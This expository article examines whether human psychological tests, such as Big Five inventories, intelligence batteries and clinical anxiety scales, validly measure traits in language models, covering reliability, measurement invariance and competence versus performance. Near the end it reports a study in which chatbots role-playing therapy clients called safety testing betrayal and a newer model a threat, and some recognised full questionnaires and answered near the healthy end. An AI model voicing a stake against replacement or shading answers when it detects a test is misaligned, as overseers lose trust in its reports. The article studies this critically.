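# Comparing AI systems with human psychology: what the comparisons can and cannot establish

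## What is compared, and what a comparison can claim

Psychologists have been building tests for people for more than a century, including personality questionnaires, batteries of reasoning problems, surveys of values and economic games. Researchers now give many of the same tests to AI systems and compare the results with human data. In its 2023 technical report on the language model GPT-4, OpenAI compared the model's marks in exams such as the SAT and the LSAT with the distribution of human marks. Other groups have given language models personality inventories, tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and scales for Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* and object to the conclusions that people draw from it.

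Studies that compare AI systems with people often conclude, for instance, that a chatbot is more agreeable than the average person. To understand that claim, a reader needs to know what agreeableness is, how psychologists score it, and what a chatbot is.

### From many answers to one trait

Psychologists call a quality such as friendliness a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) contrasts height, which anyone can measure directly, with constructs, which have to be inferred from things that can be observed, usually answers to questions or results on tasks. One question is poor evidence, because the wording may confuse people or the respondent may be tired. These problems differ from question to question, but whatever the questions have in common affects all the answers, so psychologists ask many questions and look for answers that rise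 and fall together.

The best-known set of personality constructs, the Big Five, grew out of work in the 1920s and 1930s, when several psychologists began extracting from the dictionary every word that describes personality (John et al., 2008). They assumed that people have coined words for most of the socially important differences in personality, an idea now called the lexical hypothesis. Later researchers had people rate themselves, or people they knew, on hundreds of these adjectives, then computed the correlation between each pair. A correlation, written *r*, is 1 when two ratings rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. People who call themselves kind also tend to call themselves considerate, but their rating for "kind" predicts their rating for "organised" much less well.

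Factor analysis is the statistical procedure that looks for a small number of underlying dimensions from which one could roughly rebuild that whole table of correlations. For English adjectives it gives five: extraversion (energy and sociability), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation), conscientiousness (planning and self-control), neuroticism (proneness to distress) and openness (curiosity and imagination). Saucier (1998) notes that the same five summarise people's descriptions of others as well as of themselves. The model behind the procedure is short:

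*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

Here *X* is a person's answer to one question, such as how readily they forgive, and *ξ* (xi) is the person's agreeableness, which nobody observes. The baseline *α* allows for questions that almost everyone answers "yes". The factor loading *λ* is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and *ε* is everything else that raised or lowered the answer. Some questions are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less of the trait ("I start quarrels"), and the scorer flips those answers before adding up the total.

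The five-factor model of personality is well known, but the number five is not firmly established. *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* reports that early studies in Dutch, English and German agreed on five factors, but Hungarian adjectives pointed to six, and Italian and French adjectives later gave similar six-factor results. *Observer Bias* makes a more fundamental criticism of the whole approach, which is that it analyses only words that describe behaviour, not behaviour itself. This matters especially for AI systems, because a system that learns from human writing could learn which trait words tend to go together and fill in a questionnaire accordingly, whether or not it behaves as the words describe.

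Psychologists mapped mental abilities in the same way, using test scores instead of adjectives. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and some tests correlate more closely than the rest. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* suggests this might be because the tests use the same kind of material (words, numbers, pictures) or because they call for the same mental operation, such as memorising. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published a synthesis of hundreds of data sets and proposed three layers, with many narrow abilities at the bottom, a handful of broad ones in the middle and a single general factor, *g*, at the top. The broad abilities include short-term memory, processing speed and crystallised intelligence, which is roughly acquired knowledge. Combined with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn, this model became the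 Cattell–Horn–Carroll framework, which underlies most major intelligence tests.

Horn and Carroll disagreed about what *g*, the general factor in intelligence tests, is. In *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023), McGrew, who worked with both, distinguishes psychometric *g*, the factor that accounts for the largest share of what test scores have in common, from theoretical *g*, whatever mechanism in the brain produces it. Horn thought that only psychometric *g* existed. Carroll leaned towards a real biological basis but conceded in print that the factor might be a mathematical artefact. A factor summarises correlations without identifying their cause. Specialists still dispute that cause in people after a century of data, so a factor found in a few dozen AI systems should not settle the question for machines.

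Abilities also differ in kind from dispositions such as personality traits. An ability is what a person or system can do when it tries, while a disposition is what it tends to do across situations. A nurse may be able to stay patient but seldom do so. Both abilities and dispositions count as traits if they are stable and vary between individuals. An ability test has right answers and depends on test-takers making an effort, whereas a personality questionnaire has no right answers and depends on respondents knowing themselves and being candid. The distinction applies to AI systems too. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026), a paper from the company Evolutionairy AI, points out that a model can perform well on tasks and still defer to a user's false premises, which an accuracy score would not reveal.

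### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it measures consistently. Consistency can mean agreement among the questions of one test, between two raters, or between this month's result and last month's. Agreement among questions is the easiest to check because it takes only one sitting, and the usual index for it is Cronbach's alpha, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach introduced in 1951. A six-question scale can be split into two halves of three in ten ways, and each split gives a slightly different correlation between people's totals on the two halves. *We Can Do Better*, a primer on building scales, explains that alpha is, in effect, the average of these correlations. Alpha normally lies between 0 and 1, and Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, found recommended minimums and ranges from 0.70 to 0.95.

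Alpha is easy to overinterpret, partly because it rises with the number of questions. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical scales, repeats an old calculation for a scale whose questions correlate weakly (0.30) and cover three unrelated dimensions. Alpha is 0.28 with six questions and 0.64 with eighteen, although the scale still covers three unrelated dimensions. An alpha above 0.90 may only mean that several questions ask the same thing in different words. Alpha also describes the answers of a particular sample, which is why Tavakol and Dennick want researchers to recalculate it each time they use a test. Even if a questionnaire has an excellent alpha among adults, its alpha among language models is unknown until someone calculates it.

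Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test score. A test needs some reliability to be valid, because a score that varies at random cannot track anything, but a reliable test can still be invalid. Sühr and colleagues imagine strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may well show a number. To extend their example slightly, it might show the same number every time, which would make it perfectly reliable even though it wasn't measuring a pulse.

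Evidence for validity takes several forms. The questions should cover the construct as its theory describes it, and the answers should correlate with one another as the theory predicts. Scores should also agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of different things (discriminant validity). In Kearns's example, a language model that does well on one set of mathematics problems should do well on another, and the two scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. If all the scores correlate equally, the data don't support a claim about mathematical ability in particular.

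Ratings by other people can also be used to check a questionnaire. McCrae and Costa (1987), in *Validation of the five-factor model of personality across instruments and observers*, collected 738 peer ratings of 275 adults and compared each person's average rating with their self-report. The correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.62. This agreement is far from perfect, but it would be hard to explain if the questionnaires measured only how people tend to fill in forms. Finally, scores should predict something outside the test, as intelligence test scores predict how well people learn. All this evidence comes from a defined group of people. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality test whose makers calibrated it on English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and the evidence that it is valid covers such adults.

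### The systems that take the tests

A language model is a machine-learning system trained to predict the next word in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers inside it; the largest models have billions. Because the text comes from people arguing, explaining and telling stories, a model that predicts it well can also produce arguments, explanations and stories.

A model trained only to predict text might continue a question with five more questions, so developers train it further on sample conversations and on ratings of its replies. This post-training produces an assistant character, a helpful and mostly courteous speaker. The model answers as this character unless someone asks for another, and it can write a bully's lines on request. It therefore answers a questionnaire given without special instructions as the assistant, and the results may not hold for the other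 characters it can produce.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, usually with software tools. It might search files, run a program, read the error message and try again. The software that connects the model to its tools, often called a harness, also affects what the agent does, so "the AI" in a study may be a model, a character, or a model together with its harness and tools. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, gathered records of such work from 80 models and 50 harnesses, and had to correct statistically for the task and the harness before they could attribute any tendency to a model. They also found that newer models use less collaborative language, such as "we", "please" and "thanks" (the correlation with release date was −0.68). They suspect the cause is post-training for agent work, which rewards terse execution. If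 so, a developer can change what looks like a personality trait within one product cycle.

Zhao and colleagues sort the evidence about such systems using a scheme from the personality psychologist David Funder, who distinguishes four sources of evidence about a person: what people report about themselves, what others report about them, what observers see them do, and the record of their lives, such as jobs held or arrests. AI research relies mostly on self-report, because a questionnaire costs almost nothing to run. For the reports of others, researchers commonly have a second model read a conversation and rate the first, but the rating rests only on that conversation. Behaviour is easier to observe in AI systems than in people. Psychologists struggle to watch anyone for long, and people behave differently when watched, whereas an agent's log preserves each step and anyone who has it can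 go through it again. Life outcomes have no settled counterpart, though incident reports and the service history of a deployed system probably come closest.

### Similar score, same trait, successful prediction

Suppose a language model fills in a Big Five questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5 and averages 4.6 on agreeableness. In one human sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, the averages for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so 4.6 is high. At least three claims might follow.

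The modest claim is that the model scores as a very agreeable person would. Supporting it takes only the questionnaire, fair scoring and a sensible human comparison group. But it establishes little, because many different things can produce the same score. Post-training rewards courteous replies, so a model may endorse kind-sounding sentences wherever they appear. Average-looking scores are just as easy to produce, since a model that picks the same option for every question lands near the middle once the scorer flips the reverse-keyed questions. Sühr and colleagues add that the usual study could hardly fail, because the model looks human if the averages match and can be said to have a different personality if they differ.

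The claim that the 4.6 reflects the same trait as in people is much stronger. Human agreeableness is a pattern of differences between individuals. People who say they forgive easily also tend to say they trust others, and their friends tend to describe them the same way. A single model's average contains no such pattern. To support the claim, a researcher would need answers from many models and would have to show that the questions relate to the trait in the same way in models and in people, a condition called measurement invariance. It is also unclear which models to include. Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the statistical sense, because companies may release only the ones that did well in internal tests, the field changes from month to month, and model size drives so many results.

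A further claim is that the score predicts what the model will do, and testing it requires behaviour recorded separately from the questionnaire. Zhao and colleagues compared models' self-reported agreeableness with the cooperative wording in their work records, such as "we" and "please". The correlation was −0.20, in the wrong direction and weak enough to be chance (*p* = 0.11). They put the usual correlation between a self-reported trait and matching behaviour in people at about 0.30. Polite phrasing during a coding task is a small part of agreeableness, so the score of 4.6 might still predict something else, such as how the model treats a rude customer. Even in people, for whom the trait is well established, a correlation of 0.30 means that self-report accounts for about a tenth of the variation in behaviour (0.30 squared is 0.09).

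Prediction can also succeed where the human trait is missing. Kearns describes a method by Ruan and colleagues that reduces the results of 77 language models on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to three numbers per model. These numbers predicted performance on harder tasks more accurately than formulas based on computing power or parameter count did. The first number accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation, and in Kearns's analysis it largely reflects the model's size, a design setting with no comparable equivalent in people. The forecasts worked without anyone having found a human-like reasoning ability in the models.

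The same could be true of the agreeable model. Suppose developers differ in how strongly they reward pleasing the user, and models with more of this training both score higher on agreeableness and give in faster when a user insists on a mistake. Questionnaire scores would then predict how quickly these models give in, and a hospital could reasonably use them to choose a model, even though the shared cause is training and may have little to do with what makes people agreeable. But if a developer then trained its model not to give in and left its questionnaire answers unchanged, the model would still score 4.6 and the prediction would be wrong.

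## The dispute over using human tests on machines

In a position paper at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody should report a score such as that 4.6 as the model's agreeableness. They call the practice an ontological error because researchers assume that a human trait exists in the machine, then measure how much of it there is. Several philosophers and cognitive scientists worry more about the opposite mistake, where a test made for people fails to detect an ability that the machine has.

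### Tests made for someone else

The makers of a personality questionnaire give draft questions to a sample of people and keep the ones whose answers correlate as the theory predicts. The meaning of a score therefore depends on that sample. Someone from a different population can still take the test and get a score, but the score itself doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Sühr and colleagues compare this to giving young children the SAT, a test designed for older adolescents.

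The construct that a human test measures may not apply to machines. The Big Five personality traits summarise how people with bodies and social lives differ from one another. Anxiety may not be a meaningful trait for a language model, and models may differ from one another in ways that human psychology has no terms for, because people don't vary in those ways.

Average scores that look human are also weak evidence that a test works on a model, because a model can get them by giving the same answer to every question. Suppose a test has ten questions answered from 1 to 5, and five are reverse-keyed, so that an answer of 4 is scored as 2. A model that answers 4 every time gets five 4s and five 2s, an average of 3, which is within the human range. Answering 1 or 5 every time also gives an average of 3.

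Sühr and colleagues borrow the psychologist Paul Meehl's standard that researchers should give a theory tests it would probably fail if it were false. Comparing averages does not meet this standard. It would be riskier to predict that models which agree with "I forgive easily" will disagree with "I start quarrels". In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) attribute 81–90 per cent of the variation between 56 models to response bias, compared with 9–16 per cent among people.

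### Measurement invariance

The calibration objection can be stated precisely using the earlier equation for an answer, *X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*, where *α* is the baseline, *λ* the loading, *ξ* the trait and *ε* everything else. If two test-takers share a baseline, their answers differ by 0.8 points, and *ε* averages out, then they differ on the trait by 0.8 divided by *λ*. That is one unit if *λ* is 0.8, but eight units if *λ* is 0.1.

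Psychologists usually set the unit of a trait at one standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically lie from the average. Two people often differ by one unit but almost never by eight. If a question has a loading of 0.1, a difference of 0.8 points would require a gap of eight units, so it probably comes from something other than the trait. It could also come from the baseline, *α*. If post-training makes models endorse any kind-sounding sentence, their *α* might be 0.8 higher than people's, which would produce the whole difference even if models and people were equally agreeable.

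Measurement invariance rules these possibilities out. Sühr and colleagues use the definition that William Meredith gave in 1993:

*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

*F* is the probability distribution of the answers, *y* is a level of the trait and *g* is the group. If the trait is agreeableness, for example, then once you know how agreeable a test-taker is, knowing whether it is a person or a language model should not help you predict its answers any better.

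This full version is demanding, and researchers also use weaker ones. Metric invariance requires only that the loadings match. One point on the scale then stands for the same amount of the trait in both groups, so a researcher can compare the gap between two models with the gap between two people. The baselines may still differ, so a researcher can't compare the average model with the average person. Scalar invariance also requires equal baselines, and researchers need at least this level before they can say that a model is more agreeable than most people. Full invariance further requires the leftover scatter, *ε*, to behave alike in both groups.

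Sühr and colleagues tested this on a Big Five question about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, which should load on openness. In a sample of 470 people its loading was 0.60, so openness accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in answers (0.60 squared). When GPT-4 filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the loading fell to 0.25, or about 6 per cent of the variation, and no other trait explained the answers any better. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 18 of the 60 questions, so the researchers had to leave those out. It is unclear from this result whether the question suits models badly or openness is the wrong concept for them altogether. A high Cronbach's alpha would not settle this either, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out.

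Researchers who compare human cultures disagree about whether to require strict invariance. *GYROval* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the political scientist Christian Welzel, who rejects the requirement, and Meuleman and colleagues, who defend it. Welzel's index of emancipative values fails the test across countries, except for the part about pro-choice attitudes. The benchmark's developers have a stake in the dispute, since they score models on that index. If surveys of people often fail the test, failing it cannot by itself prove that a model has no values. But the questionnaires that Meyer and colleagues examined would fail even a slightly looser standard, because models that agreed with a set of statements also tended to agree with their opposites.

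### Seven requirements, 25 studies

A careful tester would check several things besides invariance. Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024), in *Is Machine Psychology here?*, took two sets of professional standards for testing people and dropped the parts that make no sense for a machine, such as protecting the test-taker's privacy. They adapted the rest into seven requirements and checked 25 studies from June 2022 to September 2023 against them. The studies used 34 different tests.

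| Requirement | What researchers should show | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Scores stay stable across repeats, rewordings and reordered options | Several studies varied the order of the options; only one found evidence of reliability that way |
| Validity | Evidence supports the intended reading of the score | Most studies offered none |
| Suitability | The test fits what the model can take in and put out | Most widely addressed, though nobody validated the text versions of tests that originally used dolls and objects |
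| Non-disclosure | The model did not meet the test in its training data | Nine studies changed the questions; one showed that the new ones still worked |
| Validity for every model | The test works for each model in a comparison | One of ten relevant studies examined this thoroughly |
| Valid translations | The test works in each language | Two studies used more than one language; one of them relied on validated translations |
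| Transparency | Others can repeat the procedure exactly | Two studies fully complied |

No study had evidence on all seven points, even though Löhn and colleagues counted a single piece of evidence as enough for a point. Transparency scored badly because most studies tested commercial models, which companies may withdraw at any time.

Meeting one requirement can undo another. A researcher who rewrites the questions so that the model can't have memorised them has to validate the new test. Anyone who controls a model's settings can easily get perfect reliability over repeated runs by switching off the randomness in its choice of words, but the identical answers that result cover only a small part of what the model might otherwise say.

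The review describes a young field, in which 17 of the 25 studies tested only GPT-3 or its successors. Some later studies routinely repeat their measurements. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) covers nine models and seven questionnaires, with five repeats per model in Chinese and five in English. Its analysis also includes the questions that drew no scorable answer, whereas Sühr and colleagues recoded refusals as "neutral" in their GPT-4 experiment. Repeating the measurements does not establish that the questionnaires measure the human traits in models, and Löhn and colleagues advise against comparing human and model scores until someone has shown this.

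### When the test is unfair to the machine

The critics so far are mainly concerned with scores that overstate a machine's abilities. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) asks how to interpret a machine's failures. He starts from Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, which is a system's underlying knowledge or capacity, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" and has made a slip. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats than at one in which it rests on a surface. Presumably they expect unsupported objects to fall, and drop their toys because they can't yet control their hands.

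Firestone wants comparisons with machines to make similar allowances, and his examples come from image recognition. Image-recognition networks can misclassify a picture after changes too slight for people to see, and critics took this as proof that the networks process images in an alien way. Elsayed and colleagues then looked for changes that would fool networks viewing the picture through a simulated human retina. The changes that made those networks call a cat a dog also made the cat look like a dog to people who glimpsed the picture, which suggests that at least some of the difference between people and networks had come from the eye.

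Researchers can also impose a machine's limits on people. Some networks label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted, but the networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a similarly restricted choice, their choices matched the network's more often than chance would predict. In other cases, a fair comparison requires different materials. People's accuracy at recognising an object from a small patch of a photograph collapses once the patch shrinks past a critical size, whereas networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually. But the experimenters had picked those patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues picked patches by testing a network, its accuracy collapsed too.

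Fair tests sometimes confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language, but he still failed to learn its grammar. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them did little better than chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still near chance after a million examples. Those networks are now old, but the same reasoning applies to newer systems. If a system still fails after experimenters have ruled out other plausible explanations, the failure is evidence of a real difference.

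Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, examines the human side of the comparison. He uses "anthropofabulation" to mean the habit of judging animals and machines against an exaggerated picture of people. Critics often complain that neural networks need far too much data. The Go program AlphaGo trained on more than 160,000 recorded games and then played over 100 million against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that we undercount human experience. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and the brain replays such memories during sleep, so Buckner would count the session as tens of thousands of training examples instead of one. That figure is very rough because successive glimpses of the toy are nearly identical, and Buckner concedes that it is hard to decide what to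 count.

Buckner's argument about self-knowledge matters more for questionnaires. In experiments on "choice blindness", people pick one of several options, and after a distraction the experimenter hands them a different one. Most readily explain why they chose the one they were handed. Anyone who dismisses a model's self-description because it may not reflect the real causes of its behaviour should admit that human self-descriptions often don't either. Human questionnaires still have other support, such as the agreement McCrae and Costa found between self-reports and peer ratings, and the faults in human self-knowledge don't give a model's answers that support. Buckner doesn't claim they do. He sets language aside and says he isn't trying to prove a deep similarity between networks and people.

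Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the argument to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions, so they don't have to say that a model "knows" anything. They use "anthropocentric bias" to mean judging models by human standards without justifying those standards, and describe two forms of it.

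A failed test doesn't always mean a missing ability. Hu and Frank tested whether models can tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked which sentence was better than when the researchers simply compared the probabilities the model assigned to each. Answering a question about grammar requires more than knowing the grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of whether a model can follow another person's false belief, where a model that can't reply in the required format may still assign the right answer a higher probability. Unequal preparation can also affect the results. In one study people outperformed models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well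 as the people or better.

The other form, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a machine's success because the machine used a method that people don't. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if its method differs from ours, but one that only looks up memorised sums can't, since it would fail on new ones.

### Achievements, mechanisms and dispositions

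Much of the dispute goes away once it is clear what someone is claiming. The objections about population, construct and constant answering don't apply to claims such as that a model can add three-digit numbers. Arithmetic supplies the standard of success, so it doesn't matter that nobody calibrated the sums on machines, or that the model's method may be unlike ours. Simple answering habits don't help either, since always choosing the same option earns only 25 per cent on a four-option test with the right answers spread evenly.

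If the sums were in the training data, however, a perfect mark may show only that the model memorised the answers, and Millière and Rathkopf would agree that this is not competence at addition. So the non-disclosure requirement applies to tests of ability as much as to tests of personality.

The calibration objection also applies whenever someone generalises from the test. People who pass a bar exam have usually learned a good deal that it doesn't test, including that a lawyer must not invent precedents, but the same can't be assumed of a model. Sühr and colleagues mention press coverage of GPT-4 passing the bar exam, and then three lawyers whom a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. The exam mark may be accurate even if the conclusion that the model can do a lawyer's work is wrong. They also cite evidence that the ranking of models on one test carries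 over to similar tests only if the models learned from the same data. People and models didn't, so a model that beats the average person on one task may do worse than that person on a closely related one.

Claims about shared mechanisms are much harder to defend. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) explains the basic difficulty that systems with very different internals can produce the same answers. As part of a remedy, it proposes building systems that plainly don't think and showing that they match the benchmark result. A test score alone can't answer this objection, however high it is or however human the errors look. Nor do odd mistakes prove that the underlying processing is alien, as Firestone's examples show. Evidence about mechanisms has to come from experiments that distinguish one mechanism from another, or from examining the system's internals.

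The defenders of machines have least to offer on dispositions such as agreeableness. Competence, as Millière and Rathkopf define it, needs a standard of success, and agreeableness has none, so a model cannot fail at it. Confusing wording can distort a model's answers to a personality questionnaire, as it can a person's, and is worth fixing. But the argument that poor performance can hide competence doesn't show that a score of 4.6 measures the human trait.

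Even for abilities, researchers can always explain away a failure by appealing to hidden competence. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles. (If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?) Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool for running code. Which side is right depends on whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy or a separate skill that the puzzles also require. Millière and Rathkopf suggest finding out whether the failure comes from the same parts of the system that produce its successes, which usually means looking inside the model. The question is simpler for someone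 who has to use the system, because a model without the tool will fail at such puzzles whatever competence it has.

The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. In response to the objection that human cognition is the only yardstick we have, Millière and Rathkopf treat human abilities as a starting point, and they expect that research may eventually lead to new categories made for machines. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop such categories now.

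### Who is taking the test

In a study of people, the test-taker is clearly a person, but in a study of a language model it could be the model in general, one dated version of it, a character assigned by a prompt, or a single run. Löhn and colleagues found that some researchers treat one model as an individual and others treat it as a whole population. Psychologists derive traits from differences between individuals, so the choice of what to treat as an individual determines which differences researchers compare.

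In the GPT-4 experiment with the question about being inventive, each of the 100 runs played the part of one person, and the runs differed only because of randomness in how the model picks its words. The closest human equivalent is one woman filling in the same form a hundred times. Her answers might vary, but there is no reason for that variation to follow the Big Five, which describe how people differ from each other. This weakens the comparison of 0.60 with 0.25. A model with a constant level of openness could still show a low loading, because a trait that never varies can't explain variation in the answers. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, and say they did so because nobody has settled what a representative sample of models would be. Their result does count against researchers who treat repeated runs as a population and then score them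 with this questionnaire.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* treats each deployed version as an individual and repeated runs as retests, so variation between runs counts as measurement error and differences between versions count as individual differences. This is much closer to what psychologists do with people, but the paper's nine models are too few to look for factors. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) uses 50 models and 45 questionnaires, and finds that a single dimension accounts for 47.1 per cent of the variation between models.

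Even a sample of 50 models may contain fewer than 50 independent individuals. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them based on a handful of pre-trained ones. Sampling from such a list is a bit like studying human personality in a few very large families. A dimension found in such a sample may partly describe how a few companies train their models.

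People who use one product name for a model across updates are treating each update as a change within one individual. If each dated version is a separate individual, an update replaces one with another, and nobody can test the old version after the company withdraws it.

When researchers assign characters to a model, they write the differences between the characters into the prompts. If prompts describe a hundred different people and the cheerful ones also come out as talkative, the model has reproduced a link between cheerfulness and talkativeness that it could have learned from human writing. That is useful to know for simulating survey respondents, but it shows little about how the model behaves without an assigned character. Sühr and colleagues report that their own earlier experiments with such characters did not find measurement invariance either.

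The evidence doesn't settle what should count as the test-taker. Park and colleagues, whose study Löhn's group reviewed, found that a model's answers to some questions varied much as a human population's would, while on others it gave the same answer every time, as one person might. For prediction, at least, it makes sense to test the system people will actually use. If a hospital runs a particular version of a model with its own standing instructions, the test-taker is that version with those instructions, and a score from the same model without them belongs to a different test-taker.

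## Questionnaires that models answer about themselves

Chatbots that fill in personality questionnaires usually describe someone kind, organised and calm. Sophie Körner and colleagues at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz gave the same questionnaires to 70 people and seven chatbots, including two versions of ChatGPT, and published the comparison in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026. The chatbots scored higher than the people on agreeableness and conscientiousness and lower on neuroticism, according to Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026). Readers could also pick out traits such as openness and conscientiousness from a few paragraphs a chatbot wrote about itself. This is weaker support than the peer ratings McCrae and Costa collected, because a friend has watched the person behave, while these readers had only another self-report.

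### What the models score

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives typical figures for three OpenAI models, which each took the Big Five Inventory 20 times. The researchers compared the models' average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with those from an earlier survey of people.

| Trait | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People (standard deviation) |
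|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 (0.66) |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 (0.73) |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 (0.90) |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 (0.72) |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 (0.88) |

GPT-5 scores about 1.6 human standard deviations above the human average on conscientiousness and close to average on extraversion. A habit of choosing high numbers probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since it would normally raise neuroticism along with agreeableness. These three models seem to respond to what the questions say.

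*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* compares nine models with a far larger human sample, 603,322 people who had filled in a 50-question Big Five inventory, and finds much the same profile. Models and people overlapped most on extraversion. On the other four traits, the models generally scored higher and their scores varied less, with the largest gaps between models and people on conscientiousness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism).

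Those averages leave out the questions that the models didn't answer. The researchers told each model to reply "N/A" if a question had no stable counterpart in an AI system, but they asked each question up to five times until the model gave a number. Even so, the models left 13.3 per cent of questions unanswered, ranging from 1.9 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 37.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. They left 27.4 per cent of questions about emotional stability unanswered, but less than 3.4 per cent of those about dominance or sadistic impulses. The high emotional stability scores are therefore based only on the questions about feelings that a model eventually answered with a number.

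Some models appear far from calm. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in Russian, and almost all of them scored high on neuroticism in the Eysenck Personality Inventory, an older questionnaire. It's hard to say why. The language may matter, since the nine models described themselves as less emotionally stable in Chinese than in English. The Russian study also put a whole questionnaire into one prompt, while the nine-model study sent each question separately. Or the two questionnaires themselves may produce different results, which would be a serious problem for measuring how neurotic a model is.

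### What repeatable profiles show

*A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models*, a review of studies that use the Big Five and the Myers–Briggs types, identifies reproducible, model-specific answers as the most robust finding in the area. The nine-model study supports this finding. The researchers trained classifiers, which are programs that learn to sort examples into categories, on four of the five rounds of questionnaires and used them to predict which model had produced each set of answers in the fifth. Using only the answers, the classifiers were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for random guessing. Using only the list of questions a model had left unanswered, they identified the model 67 to 78 per cent of the time.

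A model's answers can identify it, but that doesn't show that they measure its personality. Handwriting also identifies people, and it isn't a measure of agreeableness. The list of questions a model skips identifies it almost as well as its answers do, and that list isn't a personality trait either. Repeatable scores are also weaker evidence of a trait in a model than in a person. Someone who retakes a questionnaire after a month has had experiences that could have changed the score, whereas a new run of the same model starts from the same parameters and the same prompt.

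Changing the prompt is a harder test. When the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the two GPT-5.4 models barely moved, while the scores of some others shifted noticeably. (The two rounds were about two months apart, so some of the shift may come from updates to the models.)

### Models as therapy clients

Clinical questionnaires give more dramatic results. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) cast ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. A researcher played the therapist, asking open questions from a list meant for real therapists and assuring the model that it would be "safe, supported and heard". All three models gave themselves a traumatic past, though the prompts never suggested one. They described training on text as a chaotic childhood, post-training as punishment, safety testing as betrayal, and the prospect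 of a newer model as a constant threat. Claude repeatedly declined the role and said that it had no feelings for the questionnaires to measure.

Still in the role of clients, the models then answered clinical questionnaires. The researchers had reworded questions that assumed a body, a family or a calendar. The GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale, is scored from 0 to 21, and in people 10 marks moderate anxiety and 15 severe anxiety. ChatGPT in its Extended Thinking mode scored 12 when it got one question per turn and 0 when it got all seven in one prompt. On a worry questionnaire, the same change lowered its score from 80, the highest possible, to 16, the lowest. ChatGPT and Grok often recognised a complete questionnaire and gave answers near the healthy end. Gemini often recognised it too but still reported symptoms. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 15 on the GAD-7 when it got one question at a time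 and 19 when it got the whole form.

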